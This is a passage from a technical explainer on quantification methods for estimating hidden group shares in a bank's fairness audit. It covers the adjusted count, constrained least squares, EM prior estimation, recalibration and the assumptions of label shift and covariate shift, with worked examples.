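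Inverting the matrix avoids that mistake but can produce negative shares. Suppose the stratum has only 100 people, and by chance the classifier labels 58 of them A, 30 B and 12 C. The inverse gives prevalences of 63.3%, 42.2% and −5.6%. No mixture of the three groups matches these counts exactly, because the table implies that if 58% of people are labelled A, at least 13.7% are labelled C. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) attributes negative estimates to estimated counts that the estimated error rates could not have produced.

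Constrained least squares deals with the problem by searching only among valid answers. It chooses the prevalences that

minimise ‖**c** − **M** **p**‖², with every prevalence at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences between the observed counts and the counts the candidate prevalences would produce. In the example, the best valid answer is 62.3% A, 37.7% B and 0% C. Setting the negative share to zero and rescaling the other two would give 60% and 40%, which fits the counts less well.

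Bunse (2022), in *On Multi-Class Extensions of Adjusted Classify and Count*, compared these approaches on a text benchmark with 28 classes, using samples of 1,000 items. For PACC, the average absolute errors per class were:

| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 2.46 |
| Each class against the rest | 2.62 |
| Matrix inverse | 1.95 |
| Constrained least squares | 1.23 |
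| Least squares with a soft-max layer | 1.06 |

The soft-max version, which Bunse proposed, computes the prevalences with a function whose outputs are always positive and sum to 1, so the search needs no explicit constraints. Correcting each class separately was worse than making no correction.

Constrained least squares also returns an answer when **M** has no inverse, but that answer may be arbitrary. As Damke and Hüllermeier explain, if a classifier labels two groups in the same proportions, their columns in the table are identical, and every way of dividing people between them fits the counts equally well. An auditor could then report the two groups' combined share, which the counts determine.

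The number of error rates also grows quickly with the number of groups. Each column adds up to 100%, so *k* groups require *k*(*k* − 1) separate rates in each stratum, which is 2 rates for two groups and 20 for five. To estimate them, the auxiliary sample needs enough members of every group among both the approved and the rejected.

### When the denominator is close to zero

The two-group correction divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates, so it magnifies errors when the classifier barely separates the groups. The bank's difference is 0.5, so an error of one percentage point in the plain count changes the estimated prevalence by two points. If the rates were 0.45 and 0.40, the same error would change it by 20 points.

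If the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, the plain count is the same at every prevalence, and the formula divides by zero. Forman shows that the formula still holds when the true positive rate is below the false positive rate, because a classifier that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right.

A classifier that separates the groups well overall can still fail to separate them within the decision strata. In Chen and colleagues' first example, where the neighbourhood determines both the decision and the label, the true and false positive rates are both 0 among the approved and both 1 among the rejected. The correction is therefore undefined in both strata, even though the classifier labels 70% of each group correctly.

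With several groups, the eigenvalues of **M** serve the same purpose as the denominator. *Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (2025) shows that properties of this kind determine how accurate prevalence estimates are. For two groups, the eigenvalues are 1 and the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the three-group table, they are 1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the smallest reflects the classifier's poor separation of B from C. If 1% of all people are relabeled from C to B, the estimated prevalence of B rises by 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3 percentage points.

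One remedy for small denominators is to change the probability threshold for assigning someone to group 1. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) describes several rules for choosing a threshold that makes the adjusted count more stable. Forman proposed calculating the adjusted count at many thresholds, discarding those where the two rates differ by 25 percentage points or less, and taking the median of the remaining estimates.

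### Results below 0 or above 1

The plain count should lie between the false positive rate and the true positive rate. When it falls outside that range, the formula gives a prevalence below 0 or above 1. This happens easily when a group is rare. In the HIV example, if there had been two false positives among the 32 uninfected people instead of one, the formula would have given a prevalence of −1.0%.

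Tasche lists three possible causes:

- label shift does not hold,
- the estimated error rates are inaccurate, or
- the classifier's underlying scores are inaccurate because it learned from too little data.

The usual response, which Forman recommended, is to clip the estimate by replacing a negative prevalence with 0 and a prevalence above 1 with 1. The true prevalence lies between these limits, so clipping always brings an out-of-range estimate closer to it. But the clipped estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the bank measured the false positive rate among the approved as 0.26 instead of the true 0.20. The corrected prevalence would be (0.25 − 0.26) ÷ 0.44, or −2.3%, which clipping turns into 0%. The bank would conclude that it had approved nobody from group 1 and that the gap was −0.526. Smoothing would hardly change this, since it adds less than half a person to the group's total.

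Clipping also biases estimates near the limits, so a rare group tends to look more common than it is. If the true prevalence is 1% and sampling error makes estimates of −3% and 5% equally likely, the estimates are right on average. After clipping they are 0% and 5%, which average 2.5%.

Clipping also hides how far out of range the original result was. Suppose Chen and colleagues' auditor used the error rates for all applicants, 0.7 and 0.3, in both strata. The corrected prevalence of group 1 would be −75% among the approved and 175% among the rejected. Clipping turns these into 0% and 100%, so the estimated gap is 100 points, the same as with the uncorrected labels and far from the true 40. The impossible values are the only sign that the error rates do not fit the strata. The *threshold optim* code in the quantification library QuaPy clips automatically, so an auditor using it would have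 to calculate the unclipped value separately.

Edwards and colleagues suggest using out-of-range results to rule out error rates. For instance, if 30% of people test positive and the specificity is above 0.7, the sensitivity must be at least 0.3, so an analyst trying a range of plausible rates should leave out any combination that breaks this limit. A result between 0 and 1 can also be wrong. As a further check, Tasche proposes repeating the correction with a different classifier. Under label shift, every classifier that separates the groups should give the same prevalence, apart from sampling error, so a large disagreement suggests that the label shift assumption is false.

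## The EM estimator: updating probabilities and prevalence together

The adjusted count and PACC correct a total but leave the individual predictions unchanged. Expectation-maximisation (EM) prior estimation corrects each person's predicted probability of belonging to group 1 and estimates the prevalence from the corrected probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published the method in 2002 in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Quantification researchers often call it SLD, from the initials of the three surnames.

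Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that the problem arose when they wanted to sort the pixels of satellite images into 11 kinds of land cover, such as forest or road. The share of each kind varied from map to map, so a classifier trained on one map did not suit another. They wanted better labels, and the estimates of the new prevalences were a by-product. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that these estimates became the main output in quantification.

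### The two updates

EM starts with a guess at the prevalence of group 1 in a decision stratum and uses it to correct every predicted probability. It then averages the corrected probabilities to update the prevalence, and repeats both steps because each depends on the other's result.

Write *s* for a person's score, meaning the attribute classifier's predicted probability that the person belongs to group 1. Write *p* for the training prevalence, which is group 1's share of the auxiliary sample, and *q* for the current estimate of its share of the deployed stratum. The estimate starts at *q* = *p*. Then repeat:

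1. updated probability = *s*(*q*/*p*) ÷ [*s*(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)], for each person
2. new *q* = average of the updated probabilities over everyone in the stratum

The first formula multiplies each group's probability by the ratio of the group's current estimated prevalence to its training prevalence, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The calculation is the same for more than two groups. Each update starts from the original score *s*, not from the previous round's probability.

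Suppose half of the auxiliary sample belongs to group 1 and the classifier gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. In the deployed stratum, 30% of people get the high score.

| Update | *q* before | Probability for a score of 0.8 | Probability for a score of 0.2 | *q* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.710 | 0.133 | 0.306 |
| 3 | 0.306 | 0.638 | 0.099 | 0.261 |
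| Limit | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.048 | 0.167 |

In the first update, *q* still equals *p*, so the scores don't change and the new estimate is their average, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. This is the same as the probabilistic count (PCC). Later updates move the estimate further from the training prevalence.

The EM estimates converge to the adjusted count. If the scores are calibrated, 80% of group 1's members and 20% of everyone else get the high score in the auxiliary sample, so the adjusted count is (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.167. The estimate of 0.38 would be right under covariate shift, and 0.167 would be right under label shift.

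### The likelihood that EM maximises

Under label shift, the features in the deployed stratum follow a mixture of two distributions:

frequency of features *x* = *q* × *f*₁(*x*) + (1 − *q*) × *f*₀(*x*)

Here *f*₁ describes the members of group 1 and *f*₀ describes everyone else. Both components stay fixed, and only the weight *q* is unknown. The likelihood of *q* is the product of the mixture frequencies over everyone in the stratum, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the *q* that maximizes this product.

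The bank does not know *f*₁ or *f*₀, which would be hard to model with dozens of features. It does not need them. By Bayes' rule, *f*₁(*x*) is *s*/*p* times the overall frequency of *x* in the auxiliary population, and *f*₀(*x*) is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*) times the same frequency. The common factor does not involve *q*, so it drops into a constant:

log-likelihood = constant + Σ log[*q* × *s*/*p* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*)]

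If the bank knew everyone's group, the best estimate of *q* would be the share of people who are members. EM replaces each missing label with the person's probability of membership, given the current *q*, and averages these probabilities to get the next *q*. Each update either raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged.

Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood rather than the global one. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that every local maximum is global because the log-likelihood is concave. It is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the prevalences. Each logarithm is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave.

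A concave function can reach its maximum at many points. For two groups, Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, shows that the maximum is unique if at least one person in the stratum has features that are more common in one group than in the other. In terms of scores, at least one person's *s* must differ from *p*. For several groups and a calibrated classifier, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, give the condition that the table of average probabilities by true group must have an inverse, which amounts to PACC's condition. EM cannot separate two groups that the adjusted count could not separate using the same probabilities.

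For two groups the auditor can skip the alternation and solve one equation. Let *R* = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *p*)/*p*], which says how many times more common a person's features are in group 1 than outside it. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives

Σ (*R* − 1) ÷ [1 + *q*(*R* − 1)] = 0

Tasche's 2017 paper defines the result of EM as the solution of this equation and traces the algorithm back to Peters and Coberly in 1976. The left side falls as *q* rises, so we can find the solution by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. In the example, *R* is 4 for the high score and 1/4 for the low one, and the solution is again 0.167.

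The likelihood can also be used to test whether the prevalence has changed. Saerens and colleagues take twice the gain in log-likelihood over the starting value and compare it with a chi-square distribution, which has one degree of freedom for two groups. With 100 people in the example, the statistic is 16.5, well above the 1% threshold of 6.6. The test assumes the scores are correct, so badly calibrated scores can also produce a significant result.

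### What finer scores add

With a two-valued score, EM gives the same estimate as the adjusted count, only more slowly. The two can differ when scores take many values. Suppose half the people who scored 0.8 instead score 0.95 and the other half 0.65. In the equation above, at *q* = 0.167, a person with 0.95 contributes 4.5 and a person with 0.65 contributes 0.75, so the clearer case has six times the weight. The adjusted count weights the two equally, and PACC weights them in proportion to their scores, whatever the prevalence.

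The gain is in precision. Tasche's 2021 paper gives the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate for a large stratum of *n* people, assuming an unlimited auxiliary sample:

variance ≈ *q*²(1 − *q*)² ÷ (*n* × variance of the updated probabilities)

No unbiased method can have a lower variance. Merging scores makes the updated probabilities less spread out, so it can only raise the variance of the estimate. In one of Tasche's examples, there are 100 people, the true prevalence is 20%, and a single normally distributed feature has a mean 1.5 standard deviations higher in group 1. The standard deviation of the maximum likelihood estimate is 7.1 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a method that matches the average of the feature. It would be 8.6 for an adjusted count that splits people at the midpoint between the two means.

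Garg and colleagues asked whether EM's advantage comes from the likelihood or from the finer scores. They compared EM with black-box shift estimation (BBSE), a machine-learning version of the adjusted count that solves for the ratio of new to old prevalence. They used simulated data and two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). The likelihood method's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when they replaced its scores with the share of each class among the items given each label, which is all that BBSE uses. On the simulated data, the error fell steadily as they divided the scores into more bins.

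That last experiment used the true probabilities. With a limited auxiliary sample, as Garg and colleagues point out, more bins can mean worse calibration.

### What miscalibrated scores do

PACC tolerates miscalibrated probabilities because it measures their averages in each group, whereas EM assumes that every score is calibrated. Suppose the classifier in the two-score example is overconfident and reports 0.9 and 0.1 where 0.8 and 0.2 would be correct. EM then treats the classifier as more accurate than it is, so it corrects too little and estimates 0.25 instead of 0.167. If the classifier were underconfident and reported 0.7 and 0.3, EM would correct too much and estimate 0.

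For symmetrical scores like these and a training prevalence of one half,

error in *q* = (reported high score − correct high score) × (1 − 2 × true prevalence) ÷ (2 × reported high score − 1)

Garg and colleagues derive a result of this form. The error grows with the miscalibration and with the gap between the training and deployed prevalence. Overconfidence therefore does no harm if the prevalence has not changed, but it does more harm as the gap widens and the auditor needs the correction more.

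EM does worse when all the scores are too high. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of both correct scores turns 0.8 into 0.87 and 0.2 into 0.29. EM then estimates a prevalence of 38.5% when the true value is 16.7%. Even in a stratum with the auxiliary sample's prevalence of 50%, it would estimate 76%. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) shifted scores in this way in simulations with 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items. As the shift grew, several of the quantifiers it compared became less accurate, and their intervals became less reliable.

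A calibrated score can still be uninformative. A classifier that gives everyone the training prevalence is perfectly calibrated, but its likelihood is flat, so EM stays at its starting value. With several groups, Garg and colleagues' guarantee requires more than calibrating each group's probability separately. Among people given, say, 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C, the true shares must be 50%, 30% and 20%.

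Moderate imperfection need not ruin the estimate. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 artificial cases, half from each class, and applied it to test sets with other prevalences. At a true 10% EM averaged 14.7%, and at a true 90% it averaged 85.6%. The adjusted count gave 18.1% and 80.9%. On three medical data sets with 100 training cases and a true prevalence of 20%, the results were:

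| Data set | EM | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% |

The comparison probably favors EM, because Saerens and colleagues measured the adjusted count's error rates on the training set, which makes its correction too small. EM's estimates on the artificial data lean towards 50%, as they would if the scores were overconfident.

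### Recalibrating before EM

The remedy is to recalibrate the scores on labelled people whom the classifier did not train on. For two groups the usual tool is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

An *a* below 1 makes overconfident scores less extreme, and *b* raises or lowers all scores. In the examples above, *a* = 0.63 would turn 0.9 and 0.1 back into 0.8 and 0.2, and *b* = −0.5 would undo the upward shift.

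Alexandari and colleagues tested recalibration with more than two classes. Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, divides the network's raw outputs by one number and has no counterpart to *b*. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant for each class, and it reduces to Platt scaling when there are only two classes. The table shows the median squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old prevalence. The first column covers CIFAR-10 with 8,000 labelled images and a severe shift. The other two cover retina photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, with 500 labelled images. Healthy eyes made up 73% of the original retina data.

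| Method | CIFAR-10 | Retina, 90% healthy | Retina, 50% healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM, original scores | 0.0080 | 0.090 | 0.35 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.081 | 0.47 |
| EM, bias-corrected scaling | 0.0002 | 0.023 | 0.40 |
| BBSE with probabilities, original scores | 0.0009 | 0.104 | 1.40 |

On CIFAR-10, uncalibrated EM did nearly nine times worse than BBSE, while bias-corrected EM did about four times better than BBSE. Temperature scaling barely helped, because it left some classes' probabilities too high on average. Recalibration was less useful with the small samples in the last column. With 500 labelled images, it made EM slightly worse at 50% healthy, and with 1,500 it made almost no difference. The bank's survey has only 500 people in each part, though Platt scaling may need less data because it fits only two numbers.

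Alexandari and colleagues also changed *p* from the share of labelled people in each class, which Saerens and colleagues had used, to the average calibrated score. They prove that only this choice makes EM stay at its starting value when nothing has shifted. In the two-score example with the log-odds shifted by 0.5, the average score in the auxiliary sample is 58%. Using 58% as *p* lowers the estimate from 38.5% to 24.2%, still well above 16.7%. Platt scaling, fitted by maximum likelihood, makes the average score equal the recorded share on the people used to fit it, so the choice of *p* matters mainly for methods without a *b*.

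Garg and colleagues bound the remaining error by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the deployment data, and the second is proportional to the calibration error. Both grow when the scores separate the groups poorly. More loan applications reduce only the first term, because the second depends on the size of the survey and on whether the recalibration formula can fit the true pattern.

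*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) proves convergence rates for a method that includes this maximum likelihood estimate, and proves that the method is robust to outliers and contaminated data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes EM with bias-corrected calibration as performing best in experiments, citing Alexandari and colleagues. It adds that later papers rarely mention the original requirement that the probabilities be reasonably accurate.

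### Running EM in each decision stratum

EM fits into Fabris and colleagues' procedure as the quantifier, so the bank runs it twice, once for the approved and once for the rejected. For each decision, the bank

1. trains the attribute classifier on the matching part of the survey, and gets the respondents' own scores by cross-validation;
2. fits the recalibration to those scores and takes their average as *p*;
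3. scores and recalibrates the applicants in the deployed stratum;
4. alternates the two updates until *q* settles.

The smoothing and the formula for the group rates then apply as before.

Each calibrated score is the share of group 1 members among the respondents with a given label. In the survey counts used for the adjusted count, the scores are 0.7 and 0.2 for approved applicants, with *p* = 0.4, and 0.84 and 0.36 for rejected applicants, with *p* = 0.6. As before, 25% of approved applicants and 40% of rejected applicants get the high score.

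| Updates | Prevalence among approved | Prevalence among rejected | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 60.0% | −0.192 |
| 1 | 32.5% | 55.2% | −0.219 |
| 5 | 18.5% | 44.8% | −0.279 |
| 10 | 13.4% | 41.1% | −0.316 |
| Limit | 10.0% | 40.0% | −0.357 |

Each run needs the prevalence from its own part of the survey. If the bank used the overall prevalence of 50% for both runs, EM would estimate that group 1 makes up 0% of the approved and 77% of the rejected, and the estimated gap would be −0.746. The bank can use one attribute classifier for both strata if it recalibrates the classifier separately for each decision.

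### When to stop

After ten updates, the bank's estimate is still well short of its limit. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five in their artificial example, but their network classified about 90% of cases correctly. Close to the limit, each update removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to it, equal to the variance of the updated probabilities divided by *q*(1 − *q*). That fraction is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. For the bank, it is 25% among rejected applicants and 12% among approved applicants.

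A loose stopping rule can therefore end the updates too early. If the bank stopped once an update changed the prevalence by less than one percentage point, it would stop at the eighth update for the approved, with an estimate of 14.8% instead of 10%. Solving the equation for *q* directly avoids this problem. With several groups, any standard method for maximizing concave functions works.

Some analysts might want to stop EM early on purpose. Saerens and Decaestecker report that EM sometimes adjusts too much, and they mention the possibility of an early stopping rule but don't propose one. Stopping early keeps the estimate close to the survey's prevalence, which limits the error from poor scores but would understate the gap in the bank's case.

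### Estimates that run to 0 or 1

EM never gives a negative prevalence, but its likelihood can be highest at 0 or 1. Tasche shows that the maximum lies strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when the stratum averages of *R* and 1/*R* are both above 1. The estimate is 0 if the average of *R* is 1 or less, and 1 if the average of 1/*R* is 1 or less.

In the two-score example, the EM estimate converges to 0 whenever 20% or less of the stratum gets the high score, the same threshold at which the adjusted count reaches 0. At 15%, the adjusted count is −8.3%, which clipping turns into 0, while EM approaches 0 gradually. After ten updates, the EM estimate is still 1.4%, which an auditor could easily mistake for a small but real group. Computing the two averages first shows whether the estimate will converge to 0 or 1. Either result has the same possible causes as an out-of-range adjusted count, plus miscalibrated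 scores.

The starting value matters only if *q* is exactly 0 or 1. The first formula then gives everyone that same value as their probability, and no later update can change it. Starting from a training prevalence between 0 and 1 avoids this.

Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, offer an alternative for small samples. They treat both the prevalence and the classifier's error rates as unknown, and compute a probability distribution over the possible prevalences. Their model uses labels or other discrete outputs, so it loses some of the detail that EM uses. But it gives a range of small prevalences instead of zero for a stratum with very few high scores, and a wide range for each of two groups that the classifier cannot tell apart.

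## What must stay the same between the labelled sample and the deployed population

The adjusted count takes the attribute classifier's error rates from the auxiliary sample, and EM takes calibrated probabilities from it. Both apply these figures to people whose groups nobody recorded, so the bank must assume that some link between features and group membership is the same in both sets of people. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that without such an assumption there is no meaningful way to infer the missing labels or even how common each label is. On their own, the features the bank has on file are compatible with any division of its applicants into groups.

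### Label shift and Fisher consistency

The usual assumption is label shift, also called prior probability shift. A group's share may differ between the two populations, but its members must have the same distribution of features in both. If 30% of group 1 in the auxiliary population rent their homes and work in retail, then 30% of group 1 among the applicants must too, and the same applies to every other combination of features. Any attribute classifier then has the same error rates within each group in both populations, because its labels depend only on features.

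Tasche's 2017 paper also proves that EM, like the adjusted count, is Fisher consistent under label shift, meaning that it is exact on whole populations. Tasche treats this property as a minimum requirement because an estimator without it can remain wrong however much data it receives. Fisher consistency does not indicate how large the error will be in a finite sample, and it always refers to a particular kind of shift.

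The same paper defines a wider kind of shift, "invariant density ratio" shift. The distribution of features within each group may change, as long as the ratio of each feature combination's frequency in one group to its frequency in the other stays the same. EM is still Fisher consistent under this shift, but the adjusted count in general is not. Tasche illustrates this with a single feature whose mean differs by two standard deviations between two classes that are equally common in the training data. The table gives the estimates for whole populations, so none of the errors comes from sampling.

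| Change between training and deployment | Method | True 5% | True 50% | True 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Adjusted count | 5.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| | EM | 5.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Distributions change, ratio stays | Adjusted count | 4.7% | 48.6% | 92.5% |
| | EM | 5.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Ratio changes to its square root | Adjusted count | 18.5% | 49.0% | 79.6% |
| | EM | 16.3% | 49.5% | 82.6% |

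EM still works under the second change because the equation that determines its estimate depends on the features only through the ratio *R*. At the true prevalence, the population version of that equation requires only that the feature frequencies in group 1 and those in group 0 have the same total. Both totals are 1, so the equation holds whatever the two distributions look like.

This kind of shift could occur if the bank made the occupation question on its application form optional. Suppose its classifier gives three scores, low, middle and high, and half of the survey respondents with a given decision belong to group 1. On the new form, a third of the people in each group who would have scored high or low leave out their occupation and get the middle score instead.

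| Score | *R* | Group 1, survey | Group 0, survey | Group 1, applicants | Group 0, applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 60% | 15% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 15% | 60% | 10% | 40% |

If 30% of the applicants belong to group 1, 19% get the high score. An adjusted count that labels only high scorers as group 1 estimates the prevalence at (0.19 − 0.15) ÷ 0.45, or 8.9%, while EM gives exactly 30%. EM loses this advantage when the ratio changes, as the last two rows of Tasche's results show.

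### When the survey already gives the gap

Label shift between the whole auxiliary population and the whole deployed population is enough to make both estimators right. But it also makes them unnecessary for measuring the demographic parity gap:

1. Under label shift, the members of each group have the same distribution of features in both populations.
2. The audited model's decision depends only on the features.
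3. The model therefore approves the same share of each group's members in both populations.
4. The gap is the difference between these two shares, so it is also the same in both.

The bank can therefore run its model on the survey respondents and compare the two groups' approval rates directly, without any attribute classifier.

Suppose label shift holds, and group 1 makes up half of the 1,000 respondents but 28% of the applicants. The model would approve about 71 of the 500 respondents in group 1 and 250 of the 500 in group 0, which gives the true gap of −0.357. Group 1 makes up 22% of the approved respondents and 63% of the rejected ones, compared with 10% and 40% among applicants. A quantifier could correct these prevalences, but it would only add sampling error, because the bank can already calculate the gap directly from the respondents.

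Fabris and colleagues correctly expect their estimates to be unbiased when label shift links the auxiliary and deployed data. But if label shift holds for the whole population, a simple count in the auxiliary sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the demographic parity gap. They acknowledge elsewhere that a practitioner could rely on that count if the gap were the same in both sets, and they design their main experiments so that it differs.

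### Label shift within decisions

Quantification is useful only if the group rates can change between the two populations, which label shift within decisions allows. It requires only that, among people who received the same decision, each group has the same distribution of features in both populations. The approved members of group 1 in the survey must resemble the approved members of group 1 among the applicants, and the same must be true of the other three combinations of group and decision. The relative sizes of the four sets can change in any way.

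Label shift in the whole population is equivalent to label shift within each decision plus an unchanged rate of positive decisions in each group. If those rates are unchanged, they can be read from the labelled sample, so the adjusted count and EM are useful when label shift holds within each decision but the group rates have changed.

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, analyses a general version of this condition called sparse joint shift. It requires label shift within each stratum, and the strata can be defined by any function of the features, including the audited model's decision. Tasche shows that applying the adjusted count within each stratum and summing the results gives the correct total. In one of the paper's examples, an infection test's sensitivity and specificity differ between two populations only because the populations differ in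 age and sex, so the test's error rates are the same in both populations within each combination of age group and sex.

The error rates have to come from the matching stratum because the decision selects people by their features, and the attribute classifier reads many of the same features. The members of group 1 whom the model approves may live in wealthier areas where few others from their group live, so the classifier recognises fewer of them. Suppose the classifier gives these results for the bank's 10,000 applicants:

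| | Group 1 members labelled group 1 | Group 0 members labelled group 1 | Plain count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 160 of 400 (40%) | 360 of 3,600 (10%) | 13% |
| Rejected | 1,800 of 2,400 (75%) | 1,080 of 3,600 (30%) | 48% |
| All | 1,960 of 2,800 (70%) | 1,440 of 7,200 (20%) | 34% |

The overall error rates, 70% and 20%, give the right prevalence for all applicants, (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ 0.50 = 28%. But applied to the two strata, they give −14% among the approved and 56% among the rejected, and the estimated gap after clipping is −0.602. With the error rates from each row, the same plain counts give 10% and 40%, and the gap is −0.357. Jaenich and colleagues use query-specific corrections for the same purpose, since a search engine also selects documents by their features.

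### A survey that some applicants answer less often

Uneven survey response rates can cause label shift within decisions. Suppose the bank surveys all 10,000 applicants after they receive their decisions. 5% of rejected members of group 1 respond, perhaps because they are more suspicious of questions about race from a bank that rejected them, compared with 10% of everyone else. The attribute classifier again has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both strata.

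| | Applicants | Response rate | Respondents | Respondents labelled group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, approved | 400 | 10% | 40 | 28 |
| Group 1, rejected | 2,400 | 5% | 120 | 84 |
| Group 0, approved | 3,600 | 10% | 360 | 72 |
| Group 0, rejected | 3,600 | 10% | 360 | 72 |

Among the respondents, the approval rate is 40 ÷ 160, or 25%, for group 1 and 50% for group 0, a gap of −0.25. This understates the true gap of −0.357 because many of group 1's rejected members are missing from the survey.

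The survey still gives the right error rates. Among rejected respondents, the classifier correctly labels 84 of the 120 members of group 1 and mislabels 72 of the 360 others, so its true and false positive rates are again 0.7 and 0.2. The plain counts for all applicants are 25% among the approved and 40% among the rejected, and the adjusted count recovers prevalences of 10% and 40% and a gap of −0.357.

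Which method the bank needs depends on what influences response:

| Response rate depends on | What the survey gets right | How to calculate the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group nor decision | Group rates and prevalences | Count approvals in the survey |
| Group only | Group rates | Count approvals in the survey |
| Decision only | Prevalence in each stratum | Put the survey's prevalences into the formula for the group rates |
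| Both | Error rates in each stratum | Use a quantifier in each stratum |

All four rows assume that response is otherwise random. If rejected members of group 1 in the countryside answered more often than those in cities, the respondents would no longer represent all rejected members of group 1, and the classifier's error rates estimated from them could be wrong.

Fabris and colleagues built this condition, label shift within decisions, into their main tests. They changed how common a group was among the approved or the rejected by sampling people at random from each combination of group and decision, which leaves the distribution of features within each combination unchanged apart from chance. Their results therefore show how well the estimators work when the condition holds, but not how often it holds for real surveys and applicants.

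### When one group's incomes rise

A change in the applicants can break the condition. Suppose the bank ran its survey last year, when its applicants were the 10,000 described earlier, and the survey gave the correct error rates of 0.7 and 0.2 for both strata. The bank's model approves people whose income is above a threshold. Over the following year, incomes rise in group 1, and 400 applicants in that group who would have fallen just below the threshold now pass it.

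Compared with the 400 members of group 1 whom the model already approved, more of these 400 live in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to group 1. The attribute classifier uses postcode and occupation but not income, so it labels 90% of them as group 1 instead of 70%. The model now approves a different set of people, although everyone's postcode, occupation and classifier label are the same as before.

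| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 members | 800 | 2,000 |
| of whom labelled group 1 | 640 (80%) | 1,320 (66%) |
| Group 0 members | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| of whom labelled group 1 | 720 (20%) | 720 (20%) |
| Plain count | 30.9% | 36.4% |
| Adjusted count with last year's error rates | 21.8% | 32.9% |
| True prevalence | 18.2% | 35.7% |

The true gap has narrowed from −0.357 to −0.214, but the adjusted count gives −0.135. The estimated number of group 1 members among all applicants is still exactly 2,800, because the classifier's overall error rates have not changed. The correction counts 160 too many of them as approved.

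In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) tested a similar change on Amazon product reviews. They trained quantifiers to estimate the share of positive reviews, using 5,000 reviews, half of them positive. Two-thirds of the positive training reviews were about books and the rest were about electronics. In the test samples, they varied only the number of positive book reviews, so the mix of books and electronics changed among positive reviews but not among negative ones. The adjusted count, PACC and EM were less accurate than in tests that changed the number of positive reviews but kept the mix the same. The two uncorrected counts were more accurate, because a new error happened to offset part of their old one. González and colleagues conclude that correcting a count can do harm when the features within a class have changed.

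"Group-conditional prior probability shift" can be confused with the label shift used here because of its name, but it concerns changes of the income kind. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) assumes that each person's group is known in the deployed population. The label that shifts is the outcome the audited model predicts, such as repayment. The share of people who would repay can change within each group, but people with the same group and outcome keep the same distribution of features.

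Suppose a model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default, in both groups. If 70% of each group would repay, the model approves 65% of each and the demographic parity gap is zero. If a recession lowers the share who would repay to 50% in group 1 alone, the model approves only 55% of that group and the gap becomes −0.10. The model still satisfies equalised odds, a fairness criterion that requires equal approval rates among people with the same outcome. Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalised odds always continues to hold after such a shift, whereas an informative model can keep demographic parity only if the changes in the two groups happen to balance.

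A shift of this kind usually violates the label shift assumption that the bank's audit depends on. When fewer members of group 1 would repay, the distribution of features changes for the group and, in general, for its approved members and its rejected members too. Asiaee and Aryan use EM to estimate how many people in a known group would repay, whereas the bank needs it to estimate how many people belong to the group.

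### When people with the same features are equally likely to belong to a group

Covariate shift instead assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of belonging to group 1 in both populations, although the distribution of features may differ. A survey meets this condition if the response rate depends only on recorded features, such as age and postcode. Among 30-year-olds in one postcode, group 1 then makes up the same share of respondents as of applicants.

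The probabilistic count (PCC) estimates prevalence correctly under covariate shift. By the law of total probability, a group's prevalence equals the average chance of belonging to it across everyone in the deployed stratum. The survey supplies that chance for each combination of features, and the applicants' records show how common each combination is. The adjusted count and EM are generally wrong under covariate shift because they assume label shift, in which the distribution of features changes only because the groups' shares change.

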